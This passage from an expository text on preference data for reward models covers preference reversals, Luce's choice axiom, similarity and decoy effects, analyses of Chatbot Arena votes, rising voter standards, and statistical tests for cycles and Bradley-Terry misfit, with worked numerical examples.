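
### What each explanation predicts for annotators

If preference reversals come from circular preferences, annotators' comparisons should contain cycles even when nobody asks for ratings. If the reversals come from the rating task, the comparisons should be mostly consistent with one another, and the ratings should differ from them in a predictable direction.

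Hsee's hypothesis predicts that direction. Readers can easily judge the tone and layout of a single answer about headaches, but may not notice that it omits a warning sign. A second answer that includes the warning makes the omission visible. The hypothesis therefore predicts that annotators will give more weight to completeness when they compare answers, and more to tone when they rate them singly. Framing effects depend on the wording, so they should appear in both formats.

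In an early study of model outputs, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected seven-point ratings of single answers and direct comparisons between answers. The two implied different preferences about 60% of the time, for human annotators and language models alike. Human annotators gave higher ratings to answers that packed in more information, but favoured accuracy when they compared answers. That fits the evaluability hypothesis, since a factual error is easier to notice when another answer contradicts it, although this explanation came after the result.

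The 60% overstates how often preferences reversed. Even unrelated verdicts would conflict only half the time if every verdict named a winner, so ties probably account for many of the conflicts. Two answers can get the same rating although the annotator prefers one in a direct comparison. Ordinary inconsistency adds more conflicts. In the memory study, 32% of repeated comparisons didn't match even though the format stayed the same. To measure the effect of the format, researchers would need to repeat both the ratings and the comparisons, then check how much more often people disagree with themselves across formats than within one.

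### Display order and the meaning of the criterion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a model should not learn the effects of wording or order of presentation. They recommend randomising the order to detect satisficing (settling for an acceptable answer to save effort).

Randomising the sides prevents a preference for the left from consistently favouring one answer, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual labels. An annotator who always picks the left answer will produce cycles in one triple in four, the same rate as someone who tosses a coin. The kidney study also swapped the patients' sides between repeats, so some of the reversals it recorded could reflect a preference for one side.

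If the dataset records the positions of the answers, a developer can estimate position bias separately. Suppose answer A beats B 73% of the time when A is on the left, but only 50% when it is on the right. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are about 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is A's real lead, and the other 0.5 is the advantage of being on the left. Without that advantage, A would win about 62% of the time. A developer who ignored the positions would treat this predictable effect as noise.

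Annotators may understand a criterion such as "helpful" differently, and repeating questions doesn't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they understand the criterion, or testing for differential item functioning, where groups that otherwise judge alike respond differently to a particular item. If the groups disagree only because they read the word differently, clearer instructions are a better remedy than a separate reward model for each group.

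### Language-model judges respond differently

Developers also use language models as judges, but the models' biases may differ from people's. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models released in 2024. They recorded which of two answers each model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user, and asked again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the models scored each answer separately.

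Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparisons magnify small and often unimportant differences. In a separate test, where the answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. Identical scores were correct because the models were supposed to judge only the formatting. With open-ended answers, some of the 35% may not be mistakes, since a rewrite can make an answer clearer as well as more assertive.

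These results seem to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that people paid more attention to accuracy when comparing answers. The difference between people and models may explain this, but so may the kind of answers being compared. A comparison can expose an error that is hard to spot in isolation, but when two answers are equally good, only style is left to decide between them. To learn which format suits human annotators, a developer would have to test them on both kinds of pairs.

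## Do the other answers people see change their verdict?

A reward model gives each answer one score, so its predicted chance that A beats B is the same whatever other answers the annotator has seen. People's verdicts often do depend on those other answers. A third answer on the screen can change how the other two compare, and the answers people saw in earlier months can change what they accept. Both effects are regular enough to measure, so they aren't noise, and neither requires a cycle of preferences.

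### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices among any number of options. Each option s has a positive value v_s, and people choose it in proportion to its share of the total. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, write the rule as:

P(s) = v_s / (sum of the values of all options in the set)

With two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model, and the scores are the logarithms of the values. With more options, the rule implies Luce's choice axiom: the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If A has a value of 2 and B a value of 1, people choose A twice as often as B, whether they see two answers or ten.

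### Near-copies share their votes

The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example about recordings. Someone torn between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony won't become much more likely to choose Beethoven if the shop also stocks the symphony under another conductor. Later writers retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus.

Gul and colleagues give an example with a train and three buses that differ only in colour:

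| Options | Each bus | Train |
|---|---|---|
| One bus and the train | 60% | 40% |
| Three buses and the train, if colour doesn't matter | 20% | 40% |
| Three buses and the train, by Luce's rule | 27% | 18% |

A new option takes votes mainly from the options it resembles, which Tversky called the similarity effect. This can happen even if nobody's preference depends on the other options. Suppose 60% of travellers always prefer any bus to the train, and 40% always prefer the train. Adding more buses then only splits the same 60% further. Annotators with fixed rankings who never make a mistake can therefore violate Luce's axiom as a group.

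### How a decoy wins votes for its neighbour

Fixed rankings can't explain the decoy effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two attributes. One set of beers was:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

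The decoy is cheaper than the competitor, but it is worse than the target at the same price, so there is no reason to buy it. Students almost never chose the decoys, yet adding one usually increased the target's share of choices. One car got 44% of choices against its competitor alone, but 66% when the options included a decoy with the same kind of weakness. The average gain across all products was 9 percentage points.

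If everyone picks the option at the top of a fixed ranking, a new option can only take votes away from the existing ones. This condition, called regularity, holds for every mixture of rankings. A decoy that reliably raises another option's share must therefore change how people compare the original options.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices without the decoys. Excluding the few cases in which they had picked a decoy, they switched between target and competitor in 109 of 541 cases (20%). In 69 of these they chose the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40 they chose it only when the decoy was absent. Ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many switches in each direction, so only the imbalance is evidence of a decoy effect. It amounts to a gain of 3 points for the target, which Huber and colleagues suspect is low because some students simply repeated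 their earlier choices.

Researchers later disputed how far the effect extends. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The limits of attraction*, argued that it may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers. They typically found no effect when people tasted a drink, or when a photo showed the quality of a hotel room. But Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that people show a smaller effect when they judge the size of shapes. They suggest distinguishing visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they don't, such as colour. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, attribute the mixed results to whether the decoy was actually inferior to the target.

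On that last account, a decoy might work among chatbot answers if one were obviously a worse version of another, such as a copy with a paragraph missing. It would be less likely to work with two independently written pages, because readers would struggle to see that one was worse in every respect. Most labelling tasks also show only two answers, so there is no third answer to act as a decoy.

### Related models on Chatbot Arena

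The similarity of the answers can matter even when people see only two. If the answers are nearly identical, people compare them on the few points where they differ, so a small but clear improvement can win most of the votes. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, and differences in people's tastes bring the vote closer to 50–50.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this idea on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. The votes cover 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Arena gives one Bradley-Terry score to each model instead of each answer, and Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, for how closely two models are related:

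log-odds that model i beats model j = k × (s_i − s_j)

They call k the pair's decisiveness. It equals 1 for unrelated models, and a higher value means the votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. They estimated k at 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes of one generation (1.14 to 1.34), and 1.12 for models of different generations from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

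For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that named a winner, but the two models' results against the same opponents imply it would win only 60.3%. In log-odds, these rates are 0.61 and 0.42, so k for this pair alone is about 1.45.

One possible reason is that the random amounts in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model aren't independent for related models. If two models write alike, whatever a voter happens to like in one answer is probably in the other too, and the shared part cancels out. In a similar model with normally distributed noise, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the random amounts, assuming no correlation between unrelated models. The share of votes for the weaker model would then depend on both how alike the answers are and how careful the voters are. A developer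 who treated this share as an error rate would wrongly conclude that people become more careful when they compare related models.

Similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. In the 2024 votes, whether two models came from the same family still mattered after Bakshi and colleagues accounted for each measure of similarity. In the 2025 votes, similar wording explained nearly all of the difference between related and unrelated models.

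### A systematic misfit without a cycle

Because k is always positive, the model with the higher score wins a majority in every pair. The majorities therefore follow the scores and can't form a cycle. Suppose a new version has a score of 1, the old version 0.5 and an unrelated rival 0:

| Pair | Score gap | k | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version against old | 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 66% |
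| Old version against rival | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| New version against rival | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 73% |

The ranking is clear, but the first two log-odds add up to 1.19 instead of 1.00, so the votes have a cyclic component without a majority cycle. More votes would measure the mismatch more precisely without removing it. The win rates satisfy the triangle inequality by a wide margin, so voters with different transitive rankings could produce them.

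Greater similarity can distort the percentages further without changing the ranking. Suppose the new version beats the old one 80% of the time, the old one beats the rival 55% of the time, and the new one beats the rival 60% of the time. These results violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least as high as the larger of the other two, but satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires it to be at least as high as the smaller. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings with this pattern.

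### Ties, timing and newer votes

Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis under different assumptions:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win for each side | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
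| Newer votes from 2025, without ties | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Ties matter because voters declare them more often for related models. Counting votes that both answers are bad, voters declare ties 44% of the time for versions and 43% for sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The estimate for versions depends heavily on how the analysis handles ties, but it stays above 1 in every row.

Timing doesn't appear to explain the effect. Arena often pairs a new model with its predecessor just after launch, when the voters and the other models may differ from those in later months, but the result barely changes if each model gets a separate score every week. A shared launch date doesn't explain it either, because unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other have a k of 0.99.

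The 2025 data contain 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but the evidence for each one alone is weak. With the same minimum number of votes per pair as in the main analysis, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37, and the intervals for the other two start at about 1. The newer votes are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The main estimates come from only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes.

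### Small gains from a correction, and almost none from cycles

Bakshi and colleagues also tested a correction for related models on votes they had held back. Ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and adding the multipliers roughly halved this error. A correction with six extra parameters, which also allowed for more ties between related models, reduced the average prediction penalty by only about 0.1%, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. When they learned the correction from older votes and applied it to newer models, they couldn't establish any gain in predicting winners.

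The leaderboard order barely changed, because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. The problem matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, but the lab can avoid it by asking people to compare the two directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 points.

More flexible models did worse than the small correction. One of them gives each language model four parameters, so it can represent patterns like rock-paper-scissors. None of the flexible models reduced the penalty by more than about 0.02% overall, and their predictions were worse than those from ordinary scores for pairs of language models missing from the training data.

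If strong, stable cycles were common among these models, allowing for them should have improved the predictions. The result suggests that a developer would gain little by modelling cycles in Arena's pooled votes. Weak cycles could still exist without improving the predictions, since a flexible statistical model can lose more accuracy by fitting noise than it gains by capturing them. Individual voters' preferences could also contain cycles that cancel out when the votes are pooled.

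### Adding a third answer

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't show whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. Eight other models answered 200 prompts, and the judges chose the best of two or three answers. Some sets of three contained answers from two related models and one unrelated model. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the two related models.

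Under Luce's axiom, the odds of the outsider beating the remaining relative should be the same whether or not the relative's sibling is in the set. They were about 10% higher when the sibling was present (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16). The sibling took a disproportionate share of its votes from its near-copy, as the bus example predicts.

Much of this shift may come from combining different prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was clear for only two of the four judges.

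An invented example shows how combining prompts can create the effect. Two siblings are good at code and an outsider is good at poetry. On a coding prompt, each sibling has a Luce value of 4 and the outsider 1. On a poetry prompt, the values are reversed:

| Prompt | First sibling | Second sibling | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Poetry | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Average | 31% | 31% | 39% |

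Without the second sibling, the first sibling would win 80% of choices against the outsider on the coding prompt and 20% on the poetry prompt, so the two would tie overall. Adding the second sibling gives the outsider a clear lead over the first, even though the odds between the first sibling and the outsider stay the same on each prompt.

The human evidence for this effect is weaker. When PRISM participants scored several answers on one screen, their ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But Claude 2.0 and 2.1 were the only pair in which one version clearly took votes mainly from the other.

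### Similarity, voters or prompts

Differences between prompts could also explain why votes between related models are more decisive. In the example, the first sibling and the outsider tie overall, although each wins easily on one prompt. If one sibling is slightly better than the other on both prompts, it keeps its lead when the results are averaged. The same would happen if the rows were two groups of voters with different tastes instead of two prompts.

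Bakshi and colleagues say they can't tell whether similarity affects each vote or the pattern comes from differences between voters. They also can't fully rule out differences between prompts. The multipliers remained when they let each model's scores vary across 20 topics, but prompts within a topic can still differ. If similarity affects each vote, the same person judging the same prompt should be more decisive when comparing near-copies. A mixture of voters could produce the multipliers even if no individual behaves this way.

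Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the effect might matter for reward models, because developers often ask annotators to compare two answers from the same model. In human comparisons of summaries, they found a k of 1.17 for two summaries from the same model, but only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training.

### Standards that rise over time

The answers people saw in earlier months may also affect their votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the same Arena log to test whether voters had become harder to satisfy. They kept only models that should not change, such as dated releases and models with published weights, and compared votes on the same pair of models in different months. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation couldn't affect their votes.

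Across 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the voters or the prompts had changed:

| Comparison | Rise per month in "both are bad" |
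|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same pair, adjusted for the type of prompt | 1.63 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 points |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

A changing pool of voters can't explain why the same voters became harsher, although Arena identifies voters only by network address. Harder prompts are a more serious alternative, because regular users may ask more of chatbots as they learn what chatbots can do. The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for features such as language, topic and difficulty, which hardly changed the estimate. Among prompts that recurred often, the rise was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes for this to be statistically significant. The best explanation of the overall pattern is that the voters themselves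 changed, but some of the rise may come from harder prompts.

Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raised people's expectations. Average model quality rose almost linearly over the period, so they can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily. Voters may also have started to read more closely and notice more flaws. Voters weren't harsher on the next vote after seeing a single strong model, which suggests that any change in expectations builds up slowly. That test measured only how often people rejected both answers, so it doesn't show whether the previous answers changed what people looked for, as in the example of the annotator who valued brevity after several rambling answers.

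### Pooling votes from different months

Choices between the two answers were much more stable. During 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. But in the 2023 record, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and recovered only partly, though few people voted then. A stable average could also hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

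A developer can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. Someone who accepts an answer in 2023 and rejects it in 2024 may have made no mistake either time. By Arena's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so anyone who looked only at rejections would have missed the improvement.

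Rising standards can also affect comparison scores if the developer counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, the stronger model's overall score falls from about 61% to 60%, although neither model has changed.

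Chen and colleagues recommend continuing to test a set of unchanged models to correct for changing standards. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" verdicts from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The adjustment suits a developer who wants to measure progress against a fixed standard. If users now need better answers, a developer who wants to satisfy them should keep the recent, harsher verdicts as they are.

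## Which statistical tests detect cycles in comparison data?

The votes on related models depart from the scoring model without forming a majority cycle. Statisticians have separate tests for departures from a scoring model and for majority cycles, as well as older tests that measure neither. The meaning of a rejection depends on the test's null hypothesis, which is the account of the data that the test is designed to rule out.

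### Counting circles

*On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) describes the oldest method. An annotator chooses once between every pair of options, and the method counts circular triads, which are sets of three options where the annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seven options make 21 pairs and 35 triads. Random choices make a quarter of triads circular, so an annotator choosing at random would average 8.75 circular triads. The maximum is 14. Kendall's coefficient of consistency runs from 1 for no circular triads to 0 for the maximum, so an annotator with five gets 1 − 5/14, or 0.64.

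Random choice is a poor baseline for annotators who have real preferences. If an annotator produces fewer cycles than random choice would, that shows only that they prefer some answers to others, which hardly anyone doubts. It doesn't explain the remaining cycles.

Suppose an annotator's stable preferences contain three circles among seven answers, and the annotator never makes a mistake. Coin tosses produce three circles or fewer only 3.3% of the time, so this annotator looks significantly consistent. Another annotator has a transitive ranking but errs on 20% of choices. This person averages 5.6 circles, and coin tosses produce five or fewer 11% of the time, so the test often can't distinguish someone with a complete ranking from someone with no view at all. (These figures come from all 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice. According to R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, a manual page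 for software that runs the test, the usual chi-square approximation may be incorrect for fewer than eight options.)

The noise floor calculated from test-retest agreement is a better baseline, but it varies by person and topic. Hendel (1977), in *Intransitivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, gave 634 students three questionnaires, on vocational needs, partners and food. The number of cycles depended partly on the student, and the overall number differed between topics.

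When every pair has several labels, researchers can instead count the triads whose majority preferences form a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 options with 10 comparisons per pair and built cycles into two of the 4,060 triads. A test based on the count detected a problem in 7.8% of simulations, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. A test that used the size of every margin detected it in 81.8%. The count performs poorly because it ignores the size of each majority and treats each triad separately.

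### The cycle-sum rule

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that one score per option can reproduce all the win rates if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero.

The first half of the rule follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds are r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A. Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero. For the other half, we can give A any score and subtract the log-odds at each step to find the next answer's score. If every loop adds to zero, every route to an answer gives it the same score.

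Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Whether scores fit then depends on how A does against C:

| A beats C | Log-odds of A over B, B over C, C over A | Loop total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.405, 0.405, −0.811 | 0 | Scores fit |
| 55% | 0.405, 0.405, −0.201 | 0.61 | Scores don't fit, but there is no majority cycle |
| 40% | 0.405, 0.405, 0.405 | 1.22 | Majority cycle |

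All three rows satisfy the triangle inequality, so people with different transitive rankings could have produced any of them.

### Separating the cyclic component

The loop total also shows how much of the pattern the scores miss. The Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and the cyclic component. With three answers and equal numbers of labels, the cyclic component of each pair is a third of the loop total. In the 55% case:

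| Choice | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| C over A | −0.201 | −0.404 | 0.203 |

The score part gives A a score of 0.40, B 0.20 and C 0. These scores predict win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, but the real rates are 60%, 60% and 55%. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, and by that measure the cyclic part is about a third of the pattern here and all of it in the 40% case.

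Singh and Davidov note that intransitivity appears when the cyclic component is larger than the score component. Here A's score is 0.40 higher than C's, so C would win a majority against A only if the cyclic component exceeded 0.40.

Even a smaller cyclic component can make a Bradley-Terry model rank the wrong answer first. In an example from Xing, A wins about 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, while B wins about 88% of its comparisons with C. With 100 labels per pair, A has about 120 wins and B has about 128. When every pair has the same number of labels, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by total wins, so B ranks first even though A beats both B and C.

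The win rates in this example can arise even if no one has a circular preference. Xing supposes that A is better than B, and B better than C, but that annotators notice some differences more easily than others. If B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages are subtle, the result is the win rates in the example. Xing also proves that win rates alone can't separate how much better an answer is from how easily people notice the difference.

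### Testing whether scores fit

The loop total in a sample of labels is almost never exactly zero, so a test has to allow for chance. With three answers, a simple test is to divide the loop total by its standard error. If each pair has 100 labels, the total of 0.61 in the 55% case has a standard error of 0.35, so it is 1.7 standard errors from zero and not significant at the 5% level. The total in the 40% case is 3.4 standard errors from zero, which is significant.

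Singh and Davidov's lack-of-fit test covers all the loops at once. They designed it for comparisons that record a margin, such as the difference between two slider ratings. The test finds the scores μ that best fit the margins, then adds up the squared misses:

R = sum over pairs of n_ij × (average margin between i and j − (μ_i − μ_j))²

Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between options i and j. If the scoring model fits and the errors are normal, R follows the distribution of a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with one term for each independent loop. The number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of options, plus one. When all pairs are compared, three options have one independent loop and 30 options have 406. A researcher simulates this sum many times and rejects the scoring model if the observed R is larger than 95% of the simulated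 values.

The same formula works for preference labels if win rates replace margins and Bradley-Terry predictions replace score differences. Singh and Davidov found this version effective in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for the labels being binary.

Searching hundreds of possible loops makes a weak pattern harder to detect. In one simulation, a test targeting the three triads that contained loops detected a weak pattern 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the general test. When the targeted test was applied to the wrong triads, it detected a stronger pattern only 35% of the time, while the general test detected it almost every time. A researcher who can predict the loop in advance, as Tversky did with his gambles, therefore needs less data if the prediction is right.

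Uneven data cause a similar problem. Singh and Davidov simulated 31 pairs with 10 or 20 comparisons each and 404 pairs with two or three on average, and they put a weak cycle among the 31 pairs. The general test detected the cycle 11% of the time, and a version restricted to those 31 pairs detected it 68% of the time.

The scoring model also failed in all nine NBA basketball seasons tested, with p-values below 0.001 in eight and 0.045 in the other. But the test treats a team's strength as fixed for the season, so injuries and transfers might account for some of the misfit. The loops also didn't persist strongly. A team in a loop had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams.

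### Comparisons that can't reveal a cycle

These tests need comparisons that form a loop. Singh and Davidov prove that if the compared pairs form a tree (a connected network without loops), R is exactly zero whatever people prefer. For example, a tree with five answers has four pairs, and some set of five scores always matches the gaps in all four pairs.

Trees are easy to create by accident. A developer gets one by comparing every new answer with the same reference answer, or by collecting only two answers per prompt, since each prompt then has only one pair. No number of such labels can reveal a cycle among the answers to a prompt.

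Singh and Davidov add that their tests can detect a misfit only if the compared pairs include a complete triad that breaks the rule. This seems too strict. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, no triad is complete, but the four pairs still form a loop whose log-odds should add to zero.

The general test can also miss cycles as options are added, if the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of options. If people give only one margin per pair, the test can't tell a misfit from ordinary variation unless the researcher already knows the size of the errors or which options are suspect. Repeated comparisons let the researcher estimate the size of the errors.

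### How much data the tests need

Makur and Singh (2024) show in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that if annotators compare every pair of n options k times, the smallest misfit to a Bradley-Terry model that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). They measure misfit as roughly the typical gap between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model.

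Halving it therefore takes four times as many labels per pair, or four times as many options. Adding options requires many more labels in total, because four times as many options make about 16 times as many pairs. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the details of the problem, so it can't be used to calculate the actual number of labels needed.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extended the result to models that use other curves to turn score differences into win rates. The choice of curve can matter. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while a model with normally distributed noise predicts 99.5%. If the first two win rates are 60%, both models predict 69%. A misfit among lopsided pairs may therefore only mean that the curve is wrong.

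The 2025 test fits the scores to half of the labels and checks them against the other half. For each pair, it estimates the squared gap between the true and predicted win rates by subtracting what chance would contribute from the raw squared gap. If the scores predict 50% and A wins 6 of 10 labels, the raw squared gap is 0.01, but chance alone would contribute about 0.027, so the estimate is −0.017 and gives no sign of misfit. If A wins 60 of 100, the estimate is 0.008. On Chatbot Arena votes, the test statistic exceeded the critical value in about 10% of random splits for small groups of models and in around 60% for 21 models. The analysis kept track of which answer came first, so a preference for one position would also count as misfit.

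### Why a misfit doesn't rule out slips

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle and its reverse are equally likely. To set the critical value in their 2024 paper, Makur and Singh therefore search the labels for cycles, replace each with its reverse, and repeat this many times. The reshuffled datasets show how large the test statistic gets when neither direction is favoured.

In the 55% case, one direction of the cycle is more likely than the other. A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45, or 16.2%, and the reverse has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.55, or 8.8%. The natural log of their ratio is 0.61, the same as the loop total.

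But random mistakes can cause such an imbalance too. The annotator from the noise-floor example, who has a fixed ranking and errs on 20% of choices, makes one circle four times as often as its reverse, which gives a loop total of 1.39. With enough labels, a lack-of-fit test would reject the Bradley-Terry model even though this annotator's mistakes are random, because the model predicts fewer mistakes between A and C than between neighbors in the ranking.

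### Why passing a test isn't evidence of transitivity

The tests of weak stochastic transitivity applied to Tversky's gambles take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a rejection is evidence of a majority cycle. If the test does not reject, the preferences may be transitive, or there may be too few labels to detect a cycle.

Tests on small samples can easily miss a real cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55% of the time. With 20 labels per pair, a test of the loop total would be significant only about 12% of the time. A developer who took a non-significant result as proof of transitivity would usually miss this cycle, and could make the preferences more likely to pass as transitive by collecting less data.

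*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity does not hold, so the developer can claim transitivity only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis.

The statistic measures how far the observed win rates are from the nearest violation. Suppose A beats B in 60% of 100 labels, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 70%. There are two ways to turn these results into a violation:

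- **A over B, B over C, C over A.** Only the last choice disagrees with the data. A's 70% against C would have to fall to 50%.
- **B over A, C over B, A over C.** Two choices disagree with the data. A's 60% against B and B's 60% against C would both have to fall to 50%.

The cost of moving a win rate p to 50% with n labels per pair is:

2n × [p × ln(2p) + (1 − p) × ln(2 − 2p)]

Moving the 70% to 50% gives 16.46. Moving one 60% to 50% gives 4.03, so moving both gives 8.05. The statistic is the smaller total, 8.05. It exceeds the critical values at the 5% level (4.23) and the 1% level (7.29), so the test rejects intransitivity at both. With the same percentages but 50 labels per pair, the statistic would be 4.03, which is below the 5% critical value, and the developer couldn't claim transitivity.

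The critical values are based on the violation that is hardest to distinguish from a ranking, in which two pairs are exactly even and the third is completely one-sided. Each even pair then falls above or below 50% by chance. Neither pair falls on the side that hides the violation a quarter of the time, one does half the time, and both do a quarter of the time. The critical values combine these three cases.

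With more than three answers, Toyoda calculates the statistic for every triad and keeps the smallest. The critical value stays the same regardless of the number of answers, because a single doubtful triad is enough to prevent the claim. But each additional answer adds triads that might be doubtful, so a longer ranking takes more labels to confirm.

Here are the three earlier cases with 100 labels per pair:

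| A beats C | Loop total in standard errors | Does the test reject the scores? | Toyoda's statistic | Does it confirm transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.0 | No | 8.05 | Yes |
| 55% | 1.7 | No | 1.00 | No |
| 40% | 3.4 | Yes | 0 | No |

From the middle row, the developer can't tell whether the Bradley-Terry model is wrong or whether the majorities are transitive. If the percentages stayed the same with 500 labels per pair, the loop total would be 3.9 standard errors from zero and Toyoda's statistic would be 5.01. The developer could then conclude that the model is wrong and that the majorities are transitive.

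An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues also takes intransitivity as the null hypothesis, but it assumes that no pair is close to 50–50. In Toyoda's simulations with two exactly even pairs, it wrongly rejected intransitivity more than 5% of the time, and more often as the number of labels grew. However, it had more power than Toyoda's test when every win rate was 55%. Toyoda's test needs the same number of labels for every pair, which few preference datasets have.

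### What each test leaves open

All of these tests assume that the comparisons are independent. If ten annotators judge each pair ten times and give the same answer every time, the 100 labels per pair contain only as much information as ten independent labels. In the 60–60–70 example, the correct statistic would then be about 0.8 instead of 8.05, and the apparent proof of transitivity would disappear.

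The table compares the tests with the five explanations for a cycle in the labels: annotator slips, the lack of a settled view, a criterion that shifts between questions, a stable circular preference, and differences between people.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular-triad count | Every choice is a coin toss | Some choices reflect preferences | All except coin tosses on every pair |
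| Lack of fit (Singh and Davidov; Makur and Singh) | One score per option fits the data | No set of scores fits | All except coin tosses on every pair |
| Weak stochastic transitivity as the null | The majorities are transitive | There is a majority cycle | Shifting criterion, stable circle, differences between people |
| Reversed test (Toyoda) | The majorities are not transitive | The majorities are transitive | All except coin tosses on every pair, but a stable circle only if other people's choices outweigh it |

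## Do human votes on language models contain more cycles than chance?

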